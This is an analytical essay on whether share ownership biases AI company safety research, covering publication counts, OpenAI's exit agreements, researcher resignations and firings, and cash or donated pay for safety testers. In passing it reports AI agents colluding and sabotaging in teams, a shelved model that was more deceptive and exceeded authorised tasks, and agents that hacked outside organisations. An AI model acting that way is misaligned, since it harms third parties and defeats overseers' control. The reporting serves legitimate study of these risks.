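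- In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average, so no program could meet both goals.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The drop was about 35 points with the next two most capable models, and 5 points or less with the two least capable. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and more likely to ignore a danger or treat it as someone else's problem. Teams did as well as a single agent when one agent was responsible for safety and the manager wrote down the safety requirements.

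This research gives a company a reason to hold back a product that runs teams of agents, but it also offers a fix that would let the company release it.

It also shows how much the counts depend on affiliations. Srinivasan was listed under Anthropic on the April paper and under Harvard on the November one. Under Delaney and colleagues' rules, a paper with a first author at Harvard would count as company research only if a company also put it on its website. Under Strauss and colleagues' rules, Anthropic would get half a paper, because two of the four authors worked there. The six universities would get nothing, because Harvard isn't one of them.

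Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which each person sends their own agent to share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse than when one agent served everybody. The lead author of that study was a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports people doing safety research, and the others were fellows, independent researchers or Anthropic employees.

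Delaney and colleagues had expected unclear blame to discourage this work, because it is hard to say who is at fault when several companies' systems interact badly. That matters less when one company sells the whole team of agents. Usefulness also became a stronger incentive, since customers won't pay for agents that can't work together. The three incentives were a reasonable guide here, but their strength changed faster than forecast.

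### Safety by design

The forecast has held up better for safety by design, at least at Anthropic. This category includes AI mathematically proven to stay within certain limits, and alternatives to deep learning. Anthropic lists no work of either kind up to July 2026. The closest posts describe ways to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model, so that developers can remove it or switch it off. Those methods still rely on deep learning and are closer to unlearning than to safety by design.

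A company would have good reason to avoid research that is years from a product, including research on safety by design, even if nobody there owned shares. Employees who expect powerful AI within a few years might also avoid safety by design, regardless of their pay, because the results could come too late.

The forecast was right about one topic at Anthropic and wrong about two. Anthropic's researchers held shares that were growing very valuable in 2025 and 2026, but they still published more on two subjects that had seemed commercially unattractive in 2024. This is some evidence against shares having a strong effect. A weaker effect is harder to rule out, because nobody knows what the researchers would have published without the shares. The forecasters also thought Anthropic was the company most likely to be an exception, and its record provides little evidence about OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

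### What companies keep to themselves

Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. Competitors could copy a method that also improves the product, and attackers could learn how to get around a safeguard. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private for that reason. Writing a paper also takes time that a researcher could spend on the next project.

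Published work could make companies' safety research look less favorable to releases than it is. It would have the opposite effect if companies mainly hid bad news. Suppose a company finishes 60 safety projects, of which 20 give it a reason to delay a model and 40 make a model better or easier to release.

| What the company does | Deployment-slowing papers | Deployment-enabling papers | Share that is deployment-slowing |
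|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Hides embarrassing results | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| Protects methods that rivals could copy | 15 | 10 | 60% |

The research is the same in every row. An outsider who saw only the papers could conclude either that the company's researchers mostly avoid work that slows deployment or that they mostly do such work.

Strauss and colleagues found signs that research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. DeepMind may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, and its staff may also have had less time for papers because the lab took charge of Google's Gemini models in this period. Output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which suggests that gaps in the database could account for some of the decline.

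Companies also release findings in forms that counts of papers can miss. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment* page included a report on unintended things Claude had done in tests and in the company's own use. Delaney and colleagues would have excluded the report if it wasn't a paper, but Strauss and colleagues count research posts from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI revealed part of what is known about one 2026 incident in a talk at a security conference, which neither count would include. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the talk showed an agent using attack methods that other agents had suggested.

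Company control can extend to university researchers. Strauss and colleagues report that partnerships with universities typically come with tight limits on access and require the company's approval before publication. So a professor who owns no shares may face the same restrictions as an employee who owns millions of dollars' worth.

### Who can study what

Researchers can only publish on what they can study. A company's staff can look inside its models, change how it trains them and read records of how people use them. Most university researchers can only send questions to a commercial model and read the answers, or work with less capable models that anyone can download. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities find it increasingly hard to examine, reproduce or challenge results from private models.

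Differences in access to models and computing power could explain some of what looks like financial bias in the choice of research topics. Universities may study social bias partly because they can measure it from a model's answers alone. Companies may study training methods because they have the computing power. For these reasons, a professor who moved to a company would change topics even if her pay stayed the same.

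A lack of data can't explain why AI companies publish so little about harms after release, since they have by far the best data on them. Strauss and colleagues suggest that legal risk partly explains it. Detailed records of how a product behaves could reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, and help someone sue. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers controlled access to such records, with legal protection for companies that share them. If universities then published much more on these harms, we would know that a lack of data had limited their research.

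### Looking for the effect of shares

Neither study recorded who owned shares. Delaney and colleagues had no comparison group outside the companies, and nearly all the company researchers probably held shares. Strauss and colleagues had a comparison group, but it differed from the companies in its employers, computing power, data, publication rules and the kind of people who join. The five companies they studied also paid staff in different kinds of equity, because Google, Meta and Microsoft were publicly traded throughout the period and Anthropic and OpenAI were not, but the companies differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show whether equity affected their research.

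A more informative study would sort papers by what they found instead of by topic, and link each result to any shares its authors owned when they chose the project. It would also need to include unpublished projects, which only the companies could disclose.

Anthropic's fellows might be a useful comparison with its staff. They work with Anthropic's researchers and publish on its blog, so if they receive no shares, they have much of the same working environment without the same financial stake. Their projects vary widely. Besides the work on training data and shared resources, one project that Anthropic reported in August 2026 used AI agents to correct faults such as deception and flattery while keeping the model just as capable. That project is plainly deployment-enabling.

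If fellows proposed more projects that would slow deployment than staff did, the staff's shares could be one reason. But fellows are often earlier in their careers, and those who hope for a permanent job also have a reason to please the company. The staff who advise them may also own shares and steer them towards certain topics. A study could reduce the advisers' influence by asking fellows and new employees to propose projects before meeting them.

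## Cases from AI companies: resignations, forfeited shares and delayed releases

Papers rarely disclose their authors' financial holdings, but researchers who leave AI companies sometimes reveal theirs. In a few cases, the public knows roughly how much money someone risked by speaking out and how the company responded.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the practice that month. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her description of the agreement, which also forbade former employees from ever admitting that it existed.

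The practice dated from 2019, as Vox reported, and worked in stages:

- New staff signed papers that committed them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release normally just gives up the right to sue, so the line attracted little attention.
- When they left, they received a release that came with the promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI gave some of them only seven days to sign.
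- If they refused, OpenAI could cancel their vested units, the form of equity it then gave its staff.
- One man who refused and consulted a lawyer received a different threat. OpenAI told him that it could exclude him from future tender offers.

The threat of exclusion was almost as serious as the threat of cancellation, because units in an unlisted company are worth little to someone who can never sell them. A listed company has less of this power, because its staff can sell vested shares without its permission once any lockup ends.

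In economic models, a shareholder keeps quiet to protect the share price. OpenAI's exit agreement gave former employees a stronger reason to keep quiet. Suppose a former employee with $2 million in units publishes a criticism that lowers the company's value by 0.1%. As an ordinary shareholder she would lose $2,000, but under the exit agreement she could lose all $2 million. OpenAI was using equity to enforce its own rule on speech, so the case combines ownership with employer direction. The rule could also have affected research elsewhere, because a former employee who tested OpenAI's models at a university would have risked her units by publishing a damning result.

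Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. TIME puts the equity he risked losing at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

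OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Gizmodo reported that he also apologised, writing that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Leaked documents soon cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) covers an equity document from April 2023 signed by Altman. He may have signed it without reading the clause, but an employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", so it would be surprising if he had missed it.

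On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also removed the promise not to disparage the company from its exit papers and released former staff from it, except those to whom OpenAI had made the same promise in return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo kept both his units and his freedom to criticise the company.

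His refusal shows that $2 million isn't enough to silence everyone, but we can't tell from his case how many others kept quiet for the money, because those who signed weren't allowed to say so.

### Former staff since the reversal

OpenAI's reversal removed the threat but left people with their equity, so it could help separate the effect of the threat from the effect of owning equity. If people who had signed became much more critical after May 2024, the threat had probably been holding them back. If those with large holdings were still less critical than those with small ones, ownership might matter too. The scandal would complicate the comparison, since it gave former staff a new reason to complain.

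Some former staff have spoken freely. Twelve filed a brief in April 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that, in an attached declaration, Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. By then, Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

Andrew Ho's case is more informative about ownership because he still had shares to lose. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in vested shares that he couldn't sell until after a stock market debut and lockup. The next morning he publicly advised former colleagues to sell what they could. He thought AI companies were overvalued and could plausibly fall by 50%, which would cost him $350,000. Under OpenAI's old one-year vesting cliff, he would have left with no shares.

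Ho's warning was about prices, not safety. One person's posts would hardly change what OpenAI is worth, so his expected loss from speaking was small, even though the shares made up much of his wealth. He also suspected that most of his former colleagues don't think much about what their shares will be worth. If he is right, shares may influence daily decisions less than their value suggests, although people can favour what pays without thinking about it.

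Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed a public letter asking for a "right to warn" about dangers without reprisal. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and wanted companies to protect the anonymity of people who raise concerns. Anonymity would protect a researcher's job and unvested shares, but her warning could still lower the value of shares she already owned.

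### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, rather than on safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him accusing the companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought the two companies were too focused on beating each other.

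He left Anthropic after four months. Staff there receive their first shares after six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, so he gave up all of his. Two more months would also have taken him almost to the company's stock market debut. The size of his grant isn't public.

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was responding to the suspicion that warnings about dangerous AI are a kind of advertising, since a product that could end humanity must be very powerful. If that were so, owning shares would lead staff to exaggerate the dangers, whereas the usual worry is that it leads staff to play them down. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, so he is unlikely to have had this motive. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

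That equity may have made it easier to leave, because someone who has already earned shares at one company can better afford to give up shares at the next. Coxon's choice is therefore weak evidence of what a colleague would do if their only savings were in unvested Anthropic shares.

He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared the company would have to cut corners later if the race continued. So nobody had suppressed his research, and he didn't accuse colleagues of softening theirs to protect their shares.

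*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon's warning much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. The two men seem to differ less about the danger than about what to do about it. A large financial stake could bias someone's judgement about what to do without making them deny any facts. But Amodei had argued for building powerful AI carefully long before his stake was worth billions.

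Employees may overestimate how much a public warning would cost them as shareholders. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days. Ten weeks later, investors still bought a record amount of Anthropic stock, although they might have paid more without the warning. Nolan reported that on the day trading began, Coxon spoke at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and people first.

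### David Robinson and the call to leave

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On a standard four-year schedule, seven eighths of his first grant would have vested by then, compared with none of Coxon's. No figure for his shares is public, so it isn't clear how much he gave up by leaving.

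In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch with too little care, and he called its culture "broken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), his main reason was that OpenAI's method of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

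Robinson's complaint is mainly about employer direction, since managers set the pace of launches. Shares could help create a culture focused on launches, because most staff gain when a launch goes well, but so could rivalry with other companies or pride in the product. His departure fits the idea that people speak more freely once most of their shares have vested, but Coxon spoke just as freely before any of his had vested.

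A few days later, on October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*. Anyone who followed his advice would have lost money. The imaginary Anthropic researcher who joined in November 2024 with 96,000 shares would still have had 50,000 unvested in October 2026. By leaving then, she would have given up shares worth $4.15 million at the offer price set the following month.

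Researchers who followed Bengio's advice would also be producing the selection effect on purpose. After leaving, they could work more independently, but they would lose the access to unreleased models that some safety work requires. Whether leaving is worth it depends partly on whether company managers act on what worried staff find.

If unvested shares keep safety researchers from leaving, few should quit in the weeks before their first vesting date, and more should quit in the weeks after it. A company could check its departure dates for this pattern in an afternoon and publish the totals without naming anyone.

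### Disputes over what researchers could study and publish

Most of these people objected to the speed of the whole industry. Disputes about particular research are more relevant to what gets studied, but few are public.

The Greek Courier (2025), a blog, describes a member of OpenAI's economics staff who left rather than keep producing work they saw as advocacy. The complaint was that internal research pointed to a high risk of automation in jobs such as customer support and routine programming, while public reports emphasised how AI would help workers. Research on job losses might not delay a model directly, but it could lead lawmakers to restrict how companies use it.

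The account is secondhand and contains no evidence that pay played a part. The alleged pressure came from the company's interest in how lawmakers and the public see AI. Any unvested shares this economist held were a reason to stay and keep quiet. The colleagues who stayed may have had the same incentive, or may have thought the reports were fair.

Kokotajlo described something similar in safety research. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said there was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of very advanced AI, and that communications staff were gaining influence over what the company published. He also estimated that nearly half of the staff who worked on those risks had left within several months. This estimate comes from one former employee who had himself quit in protest, but departures on that scale would have changed OpenAI's research even if nobody who stayed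 changed topic.

OpenAI could also limit research by withholding computing power. In 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to study how people could control AI more capable than themselves, and pledged the team 20% of the company's computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that the team didn't get the promised amount. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left, according to The Next Web. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Even if the team's members had owned no equity, they couldn't have done all their planned research without the computing power.

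OpenAI later closed two more teams. One worked on preparing for very advanced AI and closed in October 2024, when its leader resigned. The other, Mission Alignment, closed in February 2026 after 16 months. A researcher who repeatedly sees teams doing long-term work close has a good reason to choose work closer to a product, whether or not she thinks about her shares.

Firing researchers is the most direct way a company can control them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Superalignment, sent the board a memo about protecting OpenAI's models from foreign spies. By his account, which thezvi relates in *OpenAI #8*, the company gave him an official warning for the memo and, before firing him, asked about his team's loyalty and his views on safety.

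On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three more researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had regularly posted about AI safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing some with an outside safety organisation. At least some of that information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). It isn't clear that they had shared any safety findings.

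The law would probably not protect them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect people who do that, and he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted fairly.

Nothing reported about the firings suggests that shares influenced what the three did. But equity increases what their colleagues would lose if they were fired too. Someone who receives OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year in stock and has two years left to vest could lose $3 million along with her salary. OpenAI no longer threatens to take back vested equity, but the risk of losing unvested equity can still discourage people from testing the limits of its rules.

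### A shelved model and other contrary cases

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. If shares strongly discouraged bad news, staff should have struggled to stop such a major release. Reuters reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

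People with large stakes in OpenAI must have run those tests and reported the results. This is evidence against the claim that shareholders can't do research that slows deployment, but it is weaker evidence against a smaller bias.

- The delay was short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shareholders may have lost little.
- The danger to the company was unusually clear. Its agents had already hacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, and another failure could have brought lawsuits or new rules. The economic models predict that shareholders will want to know about flaws this serious.
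- Altman owns no equity in OpenAI, so the person at the top had less to lose from a delay than most of his staff.

A better test would be a borderline result, such as a model that narrowly failed a single measure. If testers recorded such a failure as a pass, outsiders would probably never learn of it.

Staff who own shares have also put pressure on their leaders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that Brockman withdrew his support after a backlash. Lovely (2026) uses internal messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* to describe the employees' part in it.

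The employees' protest against a campaign opposing regulation is compatible with their shares having a strong effect on their views or no effect. If shares had determined their views, they might have welcomed the campaign, but regulation usually applies to competitors too, which makes it less costly to shareholders.

Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He wrote this two months before the company's stock market debut and kept his job.

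This is less brave than it sounds, because general warnings about AI are part of Anthropic's public identity. The company warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A researcher who announced that the next Claude model was unsafe to sell would take a much greater risk. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan comes closer to that, because not having one reflects badly on a company that markets itself as careful.

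Anthropic's researchers have also published many unfavorable findings about Claude, including simulations in which it sabotaged code and experiments in which teams of its agents cut corners on safety. These papers show that researchers who hold shares in a company will still investigate and report faults in its models. But Anthropic chose to publish the papers, so they can't have been very unwelcome. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over her paper on large language models, which is a clearer example of unwelcome research.

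Companies may accept bad news more readily when they control its timing. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents. Yet it had reportedly known for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers found out. After the Hugging Face attack, it gave the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research six days of access, which critics thought too short. Soon afterwards, it fired Korbak for sharing information in a way that it says broke the rules. Korbak has said that he was the technical contact for METR's investigation, so he had also helped outsiders with OpenAI's permission.

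### People who stayed silent

All these cases came to light because somebody spoke or a company acted, so they don't show how many people stayed quiet to keep their shares. Suppose five researchers with serious worries resign and speak out, each giving up a large sum. The public would see the same five resignations whether only those five had such worries or 20 people did and the other 15 stayed quiet to keep their shares.

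News coverage makes the problem worse, because a researcher who forfeits millions is a better story than one who quietly picks a safer project. Even a full list of departures wouldn't help much. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names four people who had led safety, alignment or ethics work at OpenAI and had left by August 2026. Each may have left because they objected to the company's direction, had a better offer or had enough vested shares to retire. Learning whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast would also require comparing their departure rate with that of engineers and salespeople in the same months.

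People who give up shares on principle are also probably not typical employees. Many of them expect AI to cause a catastrophe soon, which gives them less reason to care about shares that vest in 2029. Coxon said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague who expects to retire on her shares would find it harder to give up the same number.

Outsiders also cannot check why anyone left. Markov joined a competitor, and Ho founded a company that will sell data to AI companies, so either could have had commercial reasons as well as the ones he gave. The same doubt applies to people who stay. A safety researcher at Anthropic may sincerely believe that she can do more good by staying, and she may not notice if her shares helped to persuade her.

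## Ways of paying researchers that loosen the tie to company value

### Cash for the people who judge risk

An AI company could remove that doubt about its safety staff by making none of their pay depend on its share price. Scholl's 2024 proposal would pay cash to risk evaluators, who judge whether a model is safe to build and release, while everyone else could still receive shares. Cash would mainly change incentives, because a tester without shares loses nothing when a launch is delayed, provided she keeps her job. It could also change who applies, since a cash offer is less attractive to someone who expects the company's value to rise sharply.

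Paying researchers in cash instead of shares would not reduce their employer's control over their work. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it judged its models unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate this kind of policy, said the earlier commitments created pressure to underplay models' abilities in internal risk assessments. An assessor on a flat salary would feel that pressure too if she knew that one high score could stop the whole company's work.

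When Scholl made the proposal, some readers doubted that AI companies had enough cash for it. One estimated that a mid-level engineer earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing equity with cash would have cost roughly $600 million a year for 1,000 engineers, but about $30 million if the change covered only 50 who judged risk.

The objection is weaker now. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its stock market debut. Paying 100 evaluators $1.5 million each in cash instead of stock would use about 0.1% of that each year. The objection is stronger for a young company with little money.

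Recruitment is a harder problem. The imaginary researcher who joined Anthropic in November 2024 accepted a grant of shares worth $1.92 million, which were worth almost $8 million at the offer price two years later. A colleague who had chosen $1.92 million in cash would have a quarter as much for the same work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, raised a related worry that if safety staff earn much less than the people who make models more capable, strong researchers with only a moderate interest in safety may choose to work on capabilities instead.

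A company could offer testers extra cash to make up for the gains they miss, but nobody knows in advance how large those gains will be. It could also pay them in units of a broad investment fund, whose value would depend much less on any one launch.

The company would also have to decide whose pay to change, since paying only testers in cash would leave the chief executive's shares in place. Researchers would have to switch pay schemes each time they moved between testing and other work, which might discourage some from becoming testers.

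No AI company appears to pay its safety testers only in cash. However, the trustees who can elect most of Anthropic's board are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has also created a class of employee shares that carries votes on a few matters but no right to any money. A company could pay its testers in cash and give them votes, so that they could influence its future without having a financial stake in it.

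### Warnings that cost the person who gives them

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had earlier suggested something similar to Scholl's proposal, said the best objection he knew of was that separate pay could make testers' warnings less persuasive to their colleagues. Colleagues have good reason to believe a tester whose warning will cost her a fortune. They are also more likely to listen to someone they see as one of their own, and paying testers separately could make them look like a rival group.

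In an invented example, a company builds 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and owning shares makes a tester slower to raise any alarm, whether correct or false.

| Tester's pay | Dangerous models she flags | Safe models she flags | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 33% |
| Shares | 6 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 67% |

If managers act only on warnings that are more likely to be right than wrong, the tester with cash stops no dangerous models, even though she flags more of them, while the tester with shares stops six. If the company has to act on every warning, the tester with cash stops nine but also causes 18 needless delays. So the objection depends on whether the bigger problem is testers who stay quiet or companies that ignore them. Greenblatt called this a key question.

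One reply is that a company should estimate risks objectively and follow rules it set in advance, so that an evaluator's loyalty and personal losses make no difference. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect AI companies to manage risk that well. Given what he knew about them, he still concluded that they should pay evaluators in cash. He would have been happier with shares if he could be confident that every evaluator was an incorruptible altruist, but he noted that giving up money is a weaker signal from someone who clearly doesn't care about it.

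A costly signal also matters less when other people can check the evidence. If a tester finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, her managers can repeat the test. Her shares make her more credible mainly when her finding rests on judgement, which is also when they are most likely to bias her.

Whether owning shares makes someone's warning more convincing also depends on the audience. Inside the company, a shareholder can tell other shareholders that a delay will hurt her as much as it hurts them. Outsiders may be more convinced by someone who, like Coxon, has given up shares in the company and so has less to gain from hype about it.

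### Carlsmith's decision to accept shares

A researcher can decline her shares even if the company keeps its pay rules. Carlsmith considered this in 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He had just written that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that none of them had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Scholl publicly asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity, since he might later conclude that it was unsafe to train or release Claude.

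Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Shares could bias his view of the facts, and they could also give him a plain reason to want something that was good for shareholders and bad for the world. He thought that refusing them would go a long way towards solving this, although a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. But the money could pay for donations, security, freedom in his later career and help for his family. He decided to accept the equity for now, with some precautions:

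- He would keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or watch its shares fall.
- He would keep discussing the question with colleagues, friends and advisers as he learned the job.
- He would sell or give up the shares if his role or the wider situation changed enough to justify it.

Low spending should help, because a loss is easier to bear when it doesn't threaten someone's home. It does less to weaken the appeal of money he hopes to give away. The plan to reconsider later also relies on him noticing, while he still holds shares, that they are biasing him. A rule fixed in advance would be more reliable, such as selling all his shares before taking part in any decision to release a model.

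Another Anthropic employee with equity said in the discussion that they had hardly ever thought about its value while arguing for things that would cost the company money. They expected more bias from having friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, and a fear of hurting people's feelings.

Moore and colleagues' experiments partly support that view, because agents on a fixed fee were still biased towards their clients. But those agents badly underestimated their own bias, so this employee's sense that the shares hardly mattered is weak evidence.

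### Giving shares away

Anthropic encourages staff to donate their shares, and about half take part in its programme. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. According to one employee in 2025, the match covered up to half of an early employee's equity and up to a quarter of a later employee's. TechCrunch estimated in November 2026 that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company's match would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share.

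A donor keeps less of any gain in the share price, so her personal incentive shrinks, but the charities she cares about gain more. The table shows how a 5% fall in the share price affects an employee with $4 million in shares.

| What she pledges | What she keeps | What charities get | Her loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 million | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| A quarter, matched 1-for-1 | $3 million | $2 million | $150,000 | $100,000 |
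| Half, matched 3-for-1 | $2 million | $8 million | $100,000 | $400,000 |

Suppose she values each dollar that goes to charity at w dollars of her own. With the 3-for-1 match, the fall in the share price costs her the equivalent of $100,000 + w × $400,000. That exceeds the $200,000 she would have lost without a pledge if w is above 0.25. With the 1-for-1 match, w has to be above 0.5. So a generous donor can care more about the share price after making a pledge than before.

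A researcher who gives away half her wealth may find it easier to justify favouring the company, because she can tell herself that the money will save lives. But someone that generous probably also cares about the people an unsafe model could hurt. If she counts their losses as well as her charities' gains, she will accept many delays that an ordinary shareholder would resist.

A pledge also leaves the tie in place until someone sells the shares. If an employee gives her shares to a charity that sells them at once, neither loses money if the price later falls. The lockup stops many of Anthropic's staff from doing this with most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Some will then use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors choose the recipients later. If such a fund keeps the shares,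 the donor's future giving still depends on Anthropic's share price.

Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable. If all seven keep their pledges, they will have an average of about $4 billion each left at that price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the founders also jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. A founder can give away 98% of her stake and still help decide how to vote the special share.

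One employee in the discussion with Carlsmith had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, went further, moving their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

The company has made a large gift of its own, which also grows with its value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund for public causes, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rose from $1.5 trillion to $2.25 trillion and the board added the shares, the fund's stake would grow from $75 billion to about $158 billion. Employees who care about those causes would have another reason to want the company to grow.

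### Safety groups that depend on the same shares

Donations from staff could also influence research outside the company, even if nobody tells the recipients what to say. Some of Anthropic's employees will probably give to groups that test or criticise AI companies. If these donors mostly like Anthropic's approach, they may support groups whose tests help it release models and pass over groups that want it to stop. Research that could slow deployment would then grow more slowly, even at organisations that have never employed a shareholder.

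The groups could also lose money when they need it most. A safety group might spend $10 million a year, with $6 million coming from donors who sell Anthropic shares. If it exposed a flaw that halved the share price, it could lose $3 million a year. The technology news site TNW points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies, so replacing one with another doesn't remove the dependence.

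METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has tried to avoid the problem. Its *Why donate?* states that it can't accept gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Under an apparently older rule, described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule doesn't obviously cover a foundation that made its money from AI shares and chooses its own grants.

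METR also depends on AI companies for access to their models. It acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use, and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't resolve. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that the companies grant this access voluntarily. METR could refuse every donation from the industry and still lose access to unreleased models if a company took offence.

Other groups accept money from AI companies and disclose it. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists the research organisation's paid work, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Readers can take these payments into account, but the list doesn't show whether the money changed which questions Epoch AI studied.

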